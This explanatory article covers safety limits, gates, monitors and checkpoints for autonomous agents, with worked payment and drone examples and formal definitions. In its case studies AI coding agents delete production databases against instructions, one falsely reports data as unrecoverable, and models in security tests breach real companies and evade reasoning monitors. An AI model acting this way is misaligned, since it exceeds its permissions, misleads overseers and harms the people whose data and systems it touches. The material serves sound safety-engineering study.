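# Declared safety limits and verification checkpoints for autonomous agents

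## Agents, limits and checks: the basic ideas

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person choosing each step. Examples include a survey drone and a language model that edits code or moves money through software tools. Since nobody approves the individual steps, the people responsible for the system need another way to keep it within limits. They commonly write the limits down as explicit values and place checks outside the agent that compare its actions with those values. This practice is much older in aviation than in software agents. Standing tests run while the agent works, and the agent goes on to the next stage only if they pass.

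One such system is a drone that photographs crops and must not cross the farm's boundary. Another is an office assistant, built on a language model, that pays invoices and may send no recipient more than €500 in a day. The laws of motion determine how close to the boundary the drone can safely fly, while the assistant needs an accurate record of what it has already paid to stay within its limit.

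### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a request.

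Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the test file, edits the code, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. The whole task takes three rounds with tool calls and one final message.

In this arrangement, the model requests an action, such as editing a file or making a bank transfer, and ordinary software carries it out, so a check can run between the request and the action. A drone has the same gap between command and action. Its navigation software issues a velocity command, the motor controller carries it out, and sensors report the new position, in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Checks can be placed at four points in the loop.

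| Place in the loop | What a check can still do there | Payments assistant | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Block or change it | Would this payment take the recipient past today's cap? | Would this command leave too little room to brake? |
| After an action | Detect an error, record it, start a correction | Does the bank's ledger show the amount requested? | Does the measured position match the expected one? |
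| Between stages | Withhold the next stage | Does the batch match the approved invoices before sending begins? | Does the planned route stay inside the boundary before take-off? |
| At the end | Refuse the result | Has the bank confirmed every payment? | Is the drone on its pad, with no crossing in the flight log? |

Commercial agent software lets developers run their own code at these points. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events that can trigger such code, including when a tool call is about to execute (the code can block it), when the agent marks a task as completed, and when it finishes responding. Successful and failed tool calls trigger separate events. This matters for payments because a request that times out may still have moved the money, and a check that runs only after successful calls would miss that payment.

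The loop continues after a call is blocked. The model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A check therefore has to withstand a series of proposals, each made after the model has seen the previous rejection.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes checking a complete plan before any of it runs from checking each action just before it runs. A check on the complete plan can reject it before anything irreversible happens, but an agent that picks its next action after seeing the last result often has no complete plan to check. Checking each action works for such an agent, but it can't cover actions that the model has yet to generate. Fifteen of the 38 studies use checks in advance and eight use checks at run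 time.

Some limits apply to the whole loop. Anthropic's software lets developers cap the number of tool-use rounds and the amount spent. A cap of two rounds would have stopped the test-fixing agent before its edit. Neither cap has a default value, so if a developer sets neither, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

### The parts and their names

The *envelope* is the set of states and actions in which the designers have specified that the system should operate. A *declared limit* is an explicit value or list that marks an edge of the envelope, such as the farm's boundary coordinates, a top speed, the €500 cap or the register of allowed recipients.

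A system can be inside every declared limit and still be beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything. They distinguish the constraint set, meaning the states that break no limit now, from the safe set, a part of the constraint set in which the controller can keep the system for all future time. For the drone the difference is braking distance. If it flies straight at the boundary with speed $v$ and can decelerate at no more than $a$, its distance $d$ from the line has to satisfy

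$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

and not merely $d \ge 0$. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that comes to 22.5 metres, before any allowance for wind or delay. A drone 20 metres inside the line at that speed has broken no rule and will cross the line two seconds later under full braking.

Whether the payments assistant may make a payment depends on what has already been paid. If a supplier has already received €320 today, a request for another €200 has to fail, although the same request would have passed in the morning. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a checking program for tool-using agents, starts from this kind of case. It distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether it is well-formed, since permission may depend on stored records, earlier actions or a prior authorisation. In its design, the language model proposes an action such as a refund,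 and a separate program decides whether to admit it. That program is a *gate*, a check outside the agent that allows, blocks or changes one proposed action before it takes effect. Filtering the text that goes into and out of a model does not replace a gate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey on tracing what agents did and why, makes the same point, that agents with tools require checks on the state of the run, the arguments of each call and its downstream effects.

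A *hook* is a fixed point in the agent's loop at which outside code runs automatically. The hook determines only when the code runs. That code may be a gate, or it may just write a line to a log. People confuse hooks with gates because developers so often attach gates to hooks.

A *monitor* watches the running system and reports when it crosses a limit or is about to. The drone's monitor keeps comparing $d$ with the braking distance. A *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over when a check fails. For example, the drone brakes and hovers, and the payment goes into a queue for a person.

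A *test suite* is a stored set of tests that software reruns whenever the work changes. After each edit the assistant makes to Friday's batch of payments, a suite might recompute the totals, search for duplicate invoices and compare every account number with the supplier register. A *checkpoint* is a pass/fail decision, made between stages of a task, on whether the agent may continue. For example, the assistant may not move from preparing the batch to sending it until the suite passes. Some questions have no exact rule, such as whether an invoice describes work that the company ordered. These go to a *judge*, a model or person that decides whether an action or result is acceptable.

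A check can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a violation that it lets through, and a *false block* is a permitted action that it stops. The check can also break, for example because the payment ledger is offline. A gate that *fails open* then lets the action through, and a gate that *fails closed* blocks it. Failing closed is the natural choice for payments, but a drone in flight also needs a fallback to take over, because blocking every command would leave it uncontrolled. *Reward hacking* is a separate problem in which the agent satisfies the test or score without doing the intended task. For example, the assistant might mark an overdue invoice as paid in the spreadsheet, so that the reconciliation test passes even though the supplier has not been paid.

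### Specifying, enforcing and verifying

Someone has to specify an agent's limits, a mechanism has to enforce them while the agent runs, and someone has to verify that the specification and enforcement together keep the agent within them. When a company states that its agent "has a spending limit", it may be reporting any of these three jobs.

Each job can fail even when the others are done well. If the specification ties the €500 cap to an account number, a supplier with two accounts can receive €1,000 even though the gate works correctly. The gate may also check every call to the payment tool while the assistant can still open the bank's website in a browser. Bolin mentions such a boundary in Codex, whose sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Finally,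 the specification and gate may both be sound under ordinary conditions, but nobody has tested what happens around midnight, when the gate resets its totals in one time zone and the bank closes its day in another.

Researchers do not always distinguish enforcement from verification. Dantas and colleagues use "verification" for checking a plan against a property before, during or after execution, and "enforcement" for the intervention that follows a violation. They note that researchers use "runtime monitoring" for both. Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance, their name for a monitor joined to a backup controller, as an online form of verification. Under a stricter definition, checking a single action at run time is part of enforcement. If a gate blocks one bad payment, that is only weak evidence that it will block the next. Verification produces evidence about the whole arrangement,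 such as a proof, a test campaign or a measured rate of violations.

Keeping enforcement outside the agent makes verification easier, which is probably the best reason to build gates. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller. Their argument relies on a mathematical model of how the system moves, which nobody has for an office assistant with a browser. They add that guarantees from such a model become invalid when the real system departs from it significantly.

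Verification also doesn't establish whether the limit was worth having. Engineers treat that question separately, as validation, which Hobbs and colleagues define as assessing whether a system meets the needs of its end user. For example, a company might prove that no recipient ever gets more than €500 a day, but a thief who has put forty accounts on the approved list could still collect up to that amount through each one.

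### Safety and liveness

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which stipulate that some bad thing does not happen, from *liveness properties*, which stipulate that some good thing does. For the assistant, "never send a recipient more than €500 in a day" is a safety property, and "the payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness, along with one of safety.

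They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, in which a run that stops simply repeats its last state, and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. Let $S^\omega$ be the set of all infinite sequences, $S^*$ the set of all finite ones, and $\sigma_i$ the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

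If a run violates $P$, in other words, there is a point in it after which no continuation can repair the damage. Once a recipient's payments for the day reach €520, the breach stands whatever happens next. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P,$$

so that every finite beginning still has some continuation that satisfies it. However long the bank has been silent, its confirmation could arrive tomorrow.

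A monitor observes only a finite beginning of a run. It can report a breach of the cap at a definite moment (whether a gate could have prevented the breach is a separate question), but it can never report that "eventually" has failed. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "The bank confirms within ten minutes" is a safety property because a violation is clear as soon as the ten minutes are up. Likewise, a cap on tool-use rounds turns "the agent eventually finishes" into a safety property. The wording of a requirement doesn't reliably show whether it is a safety property. "A signed approval must exist before the payment leaves" sounds like a demand for a good thing, but it is a safety property because the violation happens at an identifiable moment, when an unapproved payment leaves.

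Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Pay this invoice, but only after a manager approves it" splits into "no payment leaves before approval" and "the payment eventually leaves". Liveness matters because safety alone is easy to achieve. A drone that never takes off never crosses the boundary, and a gate that blocks every payment never breaks the cap. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure enforcement mainly by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without violating the property.

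### From the flight envelope to tool calls

Mathematicians used the word "envelope" before engineers did. The etymological entry *envelope / push the outside of the envelope* quotes Isaac Todhunter's 1871 calculus textbook, where it means the curve traced by the successive intersections of a family of curves. By the 1940s aeronautical engineers were using "flight envelope" for the limits of controlled flight. The earliest citation in the Oxford English Dictionary, according to Grammarphobia's *Pushing the etymology* (2009), is from a 1944 issue of the *Journal of the Royal Aeronautical Society*. A flight envelope is often drawn as a chart of airspeed against load factor (the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight). The envelope's boundaries are the stall at low speed, the maximum permitted speed, and the load factor the airframe can withstand.

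Pilots had to know those limits and stay within them. Electronic flight controls allowed software to enforce them, and the Airbus A320 became the first airliner with full envelope protection, in which flight computers keep the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft past a limit. Developers of automated vehicles needed something broader, because two physical quantities are not enough to determine whether a car can drive itself. They use an operational design domain, which is the set of road types, speeds, weather and times of day the system is designed for. Because these conditions can change around a car, snowfall can put even a stationary car outside its domain.

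A language-model agent's envelope consists largely of lists, running totals and permissions. Engineers can find an aircraft's limits with wind tunnels and test flights because physics sets those limits, but no such experiment will find the right cap for a supplier. People have to choose the €500 cap and maintain the ledger that the gate checks each payment against.

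## The difference between telling an agent a limit and enforcing it

The company with the payments assistant can write "never send a recipient more than €500 in a day" in the assistant's prompt, or it can have the bank refuse any transfer that would exceed that limit. Only the bank's refusal enforces the cap, because the assistant can fail to follow its prompt.

By the time the assistant proposes a payment, its prompt also holds the user's request, the files it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Given all this text $c$, the model produces each action $a$ with some probability $p(a \mid c)$. Including a sentence about the cap in $c$ makes an excessive payment much less likely in a well-trained model. The probability may still be above zero, and other parts of $c$ may raise it, such as an email from a supplier who calls a €700 invoice urgent. After the model has produced its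 action, the bank's server applies the bank's rule by comparing the day's total with the cap, and no wording in the prompt can affect that comparison.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, he had worked with the agent for nine days on an interface to a database of business contacts, and both the application and the database ran inside Replit. He then told the agent to freeze the code. He had also directed it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). During the freeze the agent deleted the production database, which held the live records. *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*, on the news aggregator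 Particle.news, puts the loss at records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The agent had write access to production throughout. The freeze was apparently only an instruction, since Particle.news lists an enforced freeze among the safeguards Replit announced afterwards, along with automatic separation of development from production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

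The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he says he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. The technology site The Stack quotes a message in which the agent, asked what had happened, said it had ignored several freeze directives and an instruction to ask permission. The message, which many reports treated as a confession, is decent evidence that the instructions were in the conversation. It is weak evidence about why the agent broke them, because the model wrote it afterwards from the text of that conversation and had just been wrong about the rollback.

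PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before they go live. When a credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

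The rule the agent quoted back to Crane prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would still take the rule to cover the deletion, as the agent did in its message, but a gate that matched the rule's literal wording would have let the request through.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it could change anything in the account. He blames Railway, which he says gave customers no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab answers that customers could already restrict a token to one project and environment, but concedes that the token-creation flow did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree on the main point, that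 a token stored in a file could delete production data.

Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made from its dashboard, which is what people mostly use. Agents mostly use its programming interface, where deletions were immediate. A Railway employee explained this difference in timing in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer had lost a volume on 13 April.

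PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The 48-hour delay now applies to both routes.

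### Security tests with an unintended internet connection

Before releasing a model, developers test its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must find hidden information on a target machine in a simulated network. In 2026 several developers learned that their models had reached real companies during tests built by one firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September Anthropic added a seventh, from January.

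Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to it, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database holding several hundred rows of production data, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it.

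Google's model Gemini reached the protected systems of three companies in a test in May, as the company confirmed in September according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). A Google executive told the news agency AFP that Gemini had stopped on its own in all three cases, The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports. OpenAI describes the same mismatch in Irregular's tests of its models, which were likewise under the impression that they had no connection. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August, in which, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately.)

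Unlike the instruction "do not delete anything", the sentence "You have no internet access" describes a limit that somebody else is supposed to have enforced. If the description is false, it may do more harm than saying nothing, because it gives the model a reason to assume that any system it reaches is part of the simulation. In July Anthropic explained the incidents largely this way and called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It partly withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, while Google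 maintains that its own case was not misalignment.

Whichever explanation is right, a sealed network would have stopped the models, and Anthropic believes one would have prevented all of its incidents. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

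### How reliably models follow a stated limit

Anthropic used the Mythos 5 incident to measure the effect a clear instruction would have had. It replayed the transcript from points near the harmful actions and inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It also varied how many turns the model took between the message and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
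|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

The same words lost more than half their effect within three turns, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. If this carries over to office work, a cap that the payments assistant reads in the morning could have much less influence by its fortieth invoice. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the replays began in the middle of a long run that had already gone wrong, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and language models graded the results. Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

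Telling Mythos 5 outright that the internet was real worked better than hinting at it. When the researchers added technical signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged the possibility but continued anyway. When they inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

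Newer models did better but were still unreliable. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise with no solution inside its stated scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

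### Where a limit can be enforced

Developers can place a limit at six layers between the model and the world. Two of these, training and prompts, influence what the model proposes. The other four can block a proposal.

| Layer | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Many kinds of harmful action, including some that no rule names | Situations unlike those in training; breaches of a company's own cap, which training never covered |
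| Prompt | Actions that the model recognises as breaking the stated rule | Actions that the model comes to treat as permitted or simulated |
| Gate | Calls that break an exact rule, including a rule about running totals | Anything that reaches its target without passing the gate |
| Credential | Every operation outside the rights it grants, whichever tool sends the request | Misuse of the rights it does grant; a broader credential left within reach |
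| Operating system | Opening files or starting programs outside an allowed set | Harm through a remote service that the agent may use |
| Network | Contact with any address outside an allowed list | A harmful request to an allowed address |

A token restricted to staging would have prevented the agent at PocketOS from deleting production data. An operating-system rule could have hidden the file containing the broader token, provided the agent's work never required that file. A network rule probably wouldn't have helped, because if staging work requires contact with Railway, a filter that checks only addresses can't distinguish a staging request from a production one.

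The payments assistant has a different weak point. A credential that limits each transfer to €500 still allows two €400 transfers to the same supplier. Enforcing the daily cap requires a running total, which either a gate or the bank can keep. The bank is the better choice because it can also block payments made through its website. Few banks will offer exactly the rule a company wants, though, so a gate may have to enforce the cap, perhaps with rules written in a dedicated policy language.

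Gates are software and can be faulty. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which was supposed to restrict agents to reading until the user approved a plan. Anthropic ran its newer safeguards over the transcripts of the three main incidents. Its classifiers for cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote so convincingly that everything was simulated. A gate or monitor that depends too much on what the model writes has some of the same weakness as a prompt. The payments gate avoids this by checking the amount, the account number and the ledger, and ignoring the assistant's reasons for paying.

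### The case for instructions

An enforced limit does not determine what an agent does after it is blocked. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and responded by finding another token. A scoped token would have blocked that workaround. Although less dependable, an instruction to stop and ask whenever a credential fails would have covered all workarounds of this kind, including ones that nobody at PocketOS or Railway had thought of.

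Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of instruction works. In one of its incidents, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target, and the model went looking for it and ended up attacking unrelated companies. It stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task, without penalty, by giving a valid reason. With the new instructions, in replays from the point where it discovered that the target was gone, the model gave up the task within four turns every time.

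Instructions can also cover judgements that nobody can write as an exact rule. "Ask me about any invoice that looks odd" might catch a hotel bill from a city that no employee has visited, and the payment tool has no field for that. Capable models usually follow instructions. Irregular reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures don't measure obedience, because a model that can reach its simulated target has little reason to look elsewhere. There is more direct evidence from Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

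Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and the evidence supports him. Advice that usually works is adequate where a mistake is easy to undo, such as a badly worded email draft that a person will read before it goes out, but it is a poor basis for a limit that a single action can break irreversibly. Even if the bank enforces a cap, the company should tell the assistant about it, so that it can refer a €700 invoice to a person straight away instead of having the payment rejected and looking for a way around the cap.

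## Choosing the numbers and keeping them correct

A bank can enforce a spending cap perfectly and still fail to protect the company if the cap was set at €500 when it should have been €200, or if somebody typed 5,000 instead of 500. Someone has to work out each number from the harm it should prevent, then keep it correct as the system changes.

### Kinds of limit

Declared limits differ in what a check has to remember in order to apply them.

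| Kind of limit | Example | What the check has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one action | No transfer above €500; no speed command above 15 m/s | Only the limit itself |
| Rate | At most ten payments an hour | The times of recent payments, or an allowance that refills |
| Cumulative budget | At most €500 per recipient per day | A total for each recipient, including pending payments, and when the day ends |
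| Allowed list | Only recipients in the supplier register | The current version of the list |
| Region or time window | Inside the farm's boundary; only on working days | The map or calendar, compared with a reliable position or clock |
| Ceiling on steps, time or money | At most 100 steps, 35 minutes or €5 for a task | A step count, start time or running cost for the whole task |

Rate limits are easy to get slightly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a method called a token bucket for agents that share an account with a model provider. The bucket holds at most $b$ permits and refills at a rate $r$, and each action uses one or more permits. The check needs to store only the current level and the time of the last update. Over a period $T$, however, the agent can use up to $b + rT$ permits. With ten permits and a refill of ten an hour, the payments assistant could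 send twenty payments in its first hour, so this bucket does not enforce "at most ten an hour".

A cumulative budget has a different timing problem. If two copies of the assistant each propose €300 for the same supplier at the same time, both may read the total spent as zero, and both payments may go out. The check avoids this by reserving the amount before the payment goes out and releasing it only if the payment definitely fails.

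### Deriving a limit from a hazard

The drone's braking distance of 22.5 metres assumed that it starts to slow down instantly. In practice it has to measure its position, decide to stop and change its motor speeds, and it keeps flying in the meantime. With speed $v$, total delay $t$ and braking $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone covers 6 metres before it begins to slow and 22.5 metres while slowing. Braking therefore has to be triggered at least 28.5 metres from the boundary.

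That figure has no margin for sensor error or wind. Suppose the drone can be 3 metres nearer the line than its sensors indicate, and a tailwind reduces its effective braking to 4 metres per second squared. The braking distance rises to 28.1 metres, and the total with the delay and the position error is 37.1 metres, which the operator might round up to 38. Adding a flat 10% to the original figure would have provided less than 3 of the 8.6 extra metres. It is safer to put each error into the formula where it acts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, in which the system model explicitly includes uncertainty about how the real system will behave. The formula must also use speed over the ground, which a tailwind increases. Underestimating that speed by 1 metre per second would make the original figure 3.5 metres too short.

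The company can reason about its payments cap in a similar way, with the delay now being the time until somebody notices a fraud. If the finance team reconciles its books every five working days, the thief with forty approved accounts can take up to

$$40 \times 500 \times 5 = €100{,}000.$$

If the company can bear a loss of only €10,000, it also needs to cap payments at €2,000 a day across all recipients or check its books more often. It can then test the proposed caps on last year's payments and count the legitimate invoices they would have blocked.

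### Braking limits in the Uber crash

A limit that guards against one hazard can make another worse. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, discarding her earlier positions each time, and did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

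Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

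On that road the car could brake at up to 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. The jerk limit was probably a tighter constraint than the braking limit, because braking that builds at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB report suggests that braking immediately, within both limits, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same braking limit, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

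These limits were not the main cause of the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian early enough to begin braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and avoided her. But the investigators concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to avoid possible radar interference.

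Uber later removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. By then its cars were testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph, the speed at which the original limits applied.

### Ceilings on steps, time and money

Developers of language-model agents usually choose ceilings from experience, since they have no equation for how long a task should take. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that defends against attacks meant to make an agent waste resources. It allows at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per task, with limits of 120 seconds for each tool call and 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) for the whole task. These ceilings overlap, since 400 tool calls of maximum length, run one after another, would take more than 13 hours, and the 35-minute limit would stop the task first.

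The experiment also had a ceiling on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The researchers chose the ceiling using one set of tasks and fixed it before testing on another. A company can do much the same by basing its ceiling on completed tasks and not raising it while a task is overrunning. *Bounded Autonomy* also reserves 10% of the token budget for recovery and allows at most three attempts. Without such a reserve, an agent could reach its ceiling partway through a change and have no budget left to undo it.

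Limiting steps does not reliably limit spending. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the cost of a task with $T$ model calls and $K$ tool calls as

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in},i} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out},i}\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j,$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of input and output tokens, $n_{\text{in},i}$ and $n_{\text{out},i}$ are the numbers of each in call $i$, and $c_j$ is the price of tool call $j$. Later steps cost more because the prompt keeps growing. If it starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, ten steps read 140,000 input tokens in total, but a hundred steps read 10.4 million. That is 74 times as much input for ten times as many steps, although providers often charge less for text that they have recently processed.

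*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Because Khan searched for complaints about cost, the cases show that overruns recur in independent projects but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Khan also tested several ways of enforcing a cap of about half a US cent on a repeating task. Step counters overshot badly, by up to 1,395% of the cap. Programs that tracked dollars but checked only after each call let one call through that went over the cap. Khan's own program reserves an upper estimate $r_i$ before each call and afterwards refunds the difference from the actual cost $c_i$. It refuses any call whose estimate exceeds what remains of the budget $B$. As long as no estimate is too low,

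$$\sum_i c_i \le \sum_i r_i \le B.$$

The cautious default estimates are four to six times the actual cost, so near the cap the program can refuse a call that would have stayed within it. The guarantee has a serious exception for models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover.

For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same estimates enforced the cap just as well. But when one agent handed work to several others in parallel, a counter that they could all read and update at once exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, through the same timing error as the two €300 payments. A version that let only one agent update it at a time never exceeded the cap.

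### Recording and changing a limit

The name `token_limit` is ambiguous because researchers count tokens in different ways. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests agents that write engineering simulations, gives each attempt 2,000,000 tokens of input and output combined. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only the agent's own output. Limits can also differ in scope. When two agents work together in the simulation study, they share the token budget, but each has its own limit of 200 steps.

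A limit's name should therefore include its unit and scope, and the rest of its definition should appear next to the value. Records for the two running examples might look like this.

| Field | Payments cap | Drone buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `max_eur_per_recipient_per_bank_day` | `min_braking_start_distance_m` |
| Value | 500 | 38 |
| What counts | Sent and pending payments to all of a supplier's accounts | Distance from the measured position to the nearest boundary |
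| Reason | Limits loss through one supplier before the next reconciliation | 15 m/s, 0.4 s delay, 4 m/s² braking, 3 m position error |
| Owner | Head of finance | Flight safety engineer |
| Review if | The bank, supplier register or reconciliation schedule changes | The speed, payload, software or position sensor changes |

The prompt, the gate and the test suite should all read the value from this one record. If a developer copies 500 into all three instead, somebody will eventually change two of the copies and miss the third. The test suite should also check that the gate applies the value.

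The agent should be able to read the record but not change it, directly or indirectly. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, allowed an agent to change its record indirectly. When one agent delegates work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's. That version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with an allowance of 100 could assign −50 to a helper and have 150 left. The next version requires every amount to be finite and non-negative.

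US securities regulation places similar requirements on brokers with direct access to trading venues, including those whose orders come from automated programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Brokers must set aggregate thresholds for each customer and for themselves, and where appropriate, finer ones by sector or security. The rule does not specify amounts, so each broker must choose its own.

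The broker must also remain responsible for that choice. The SEC requires the controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, and only authorised people may use the trading systems. According to the National Law Review, a broker should be able to explain how it chose a threshold and should record its reasons for any change. Mondaq reports that the broker must review its controls every year and that its chief executive must certify them.

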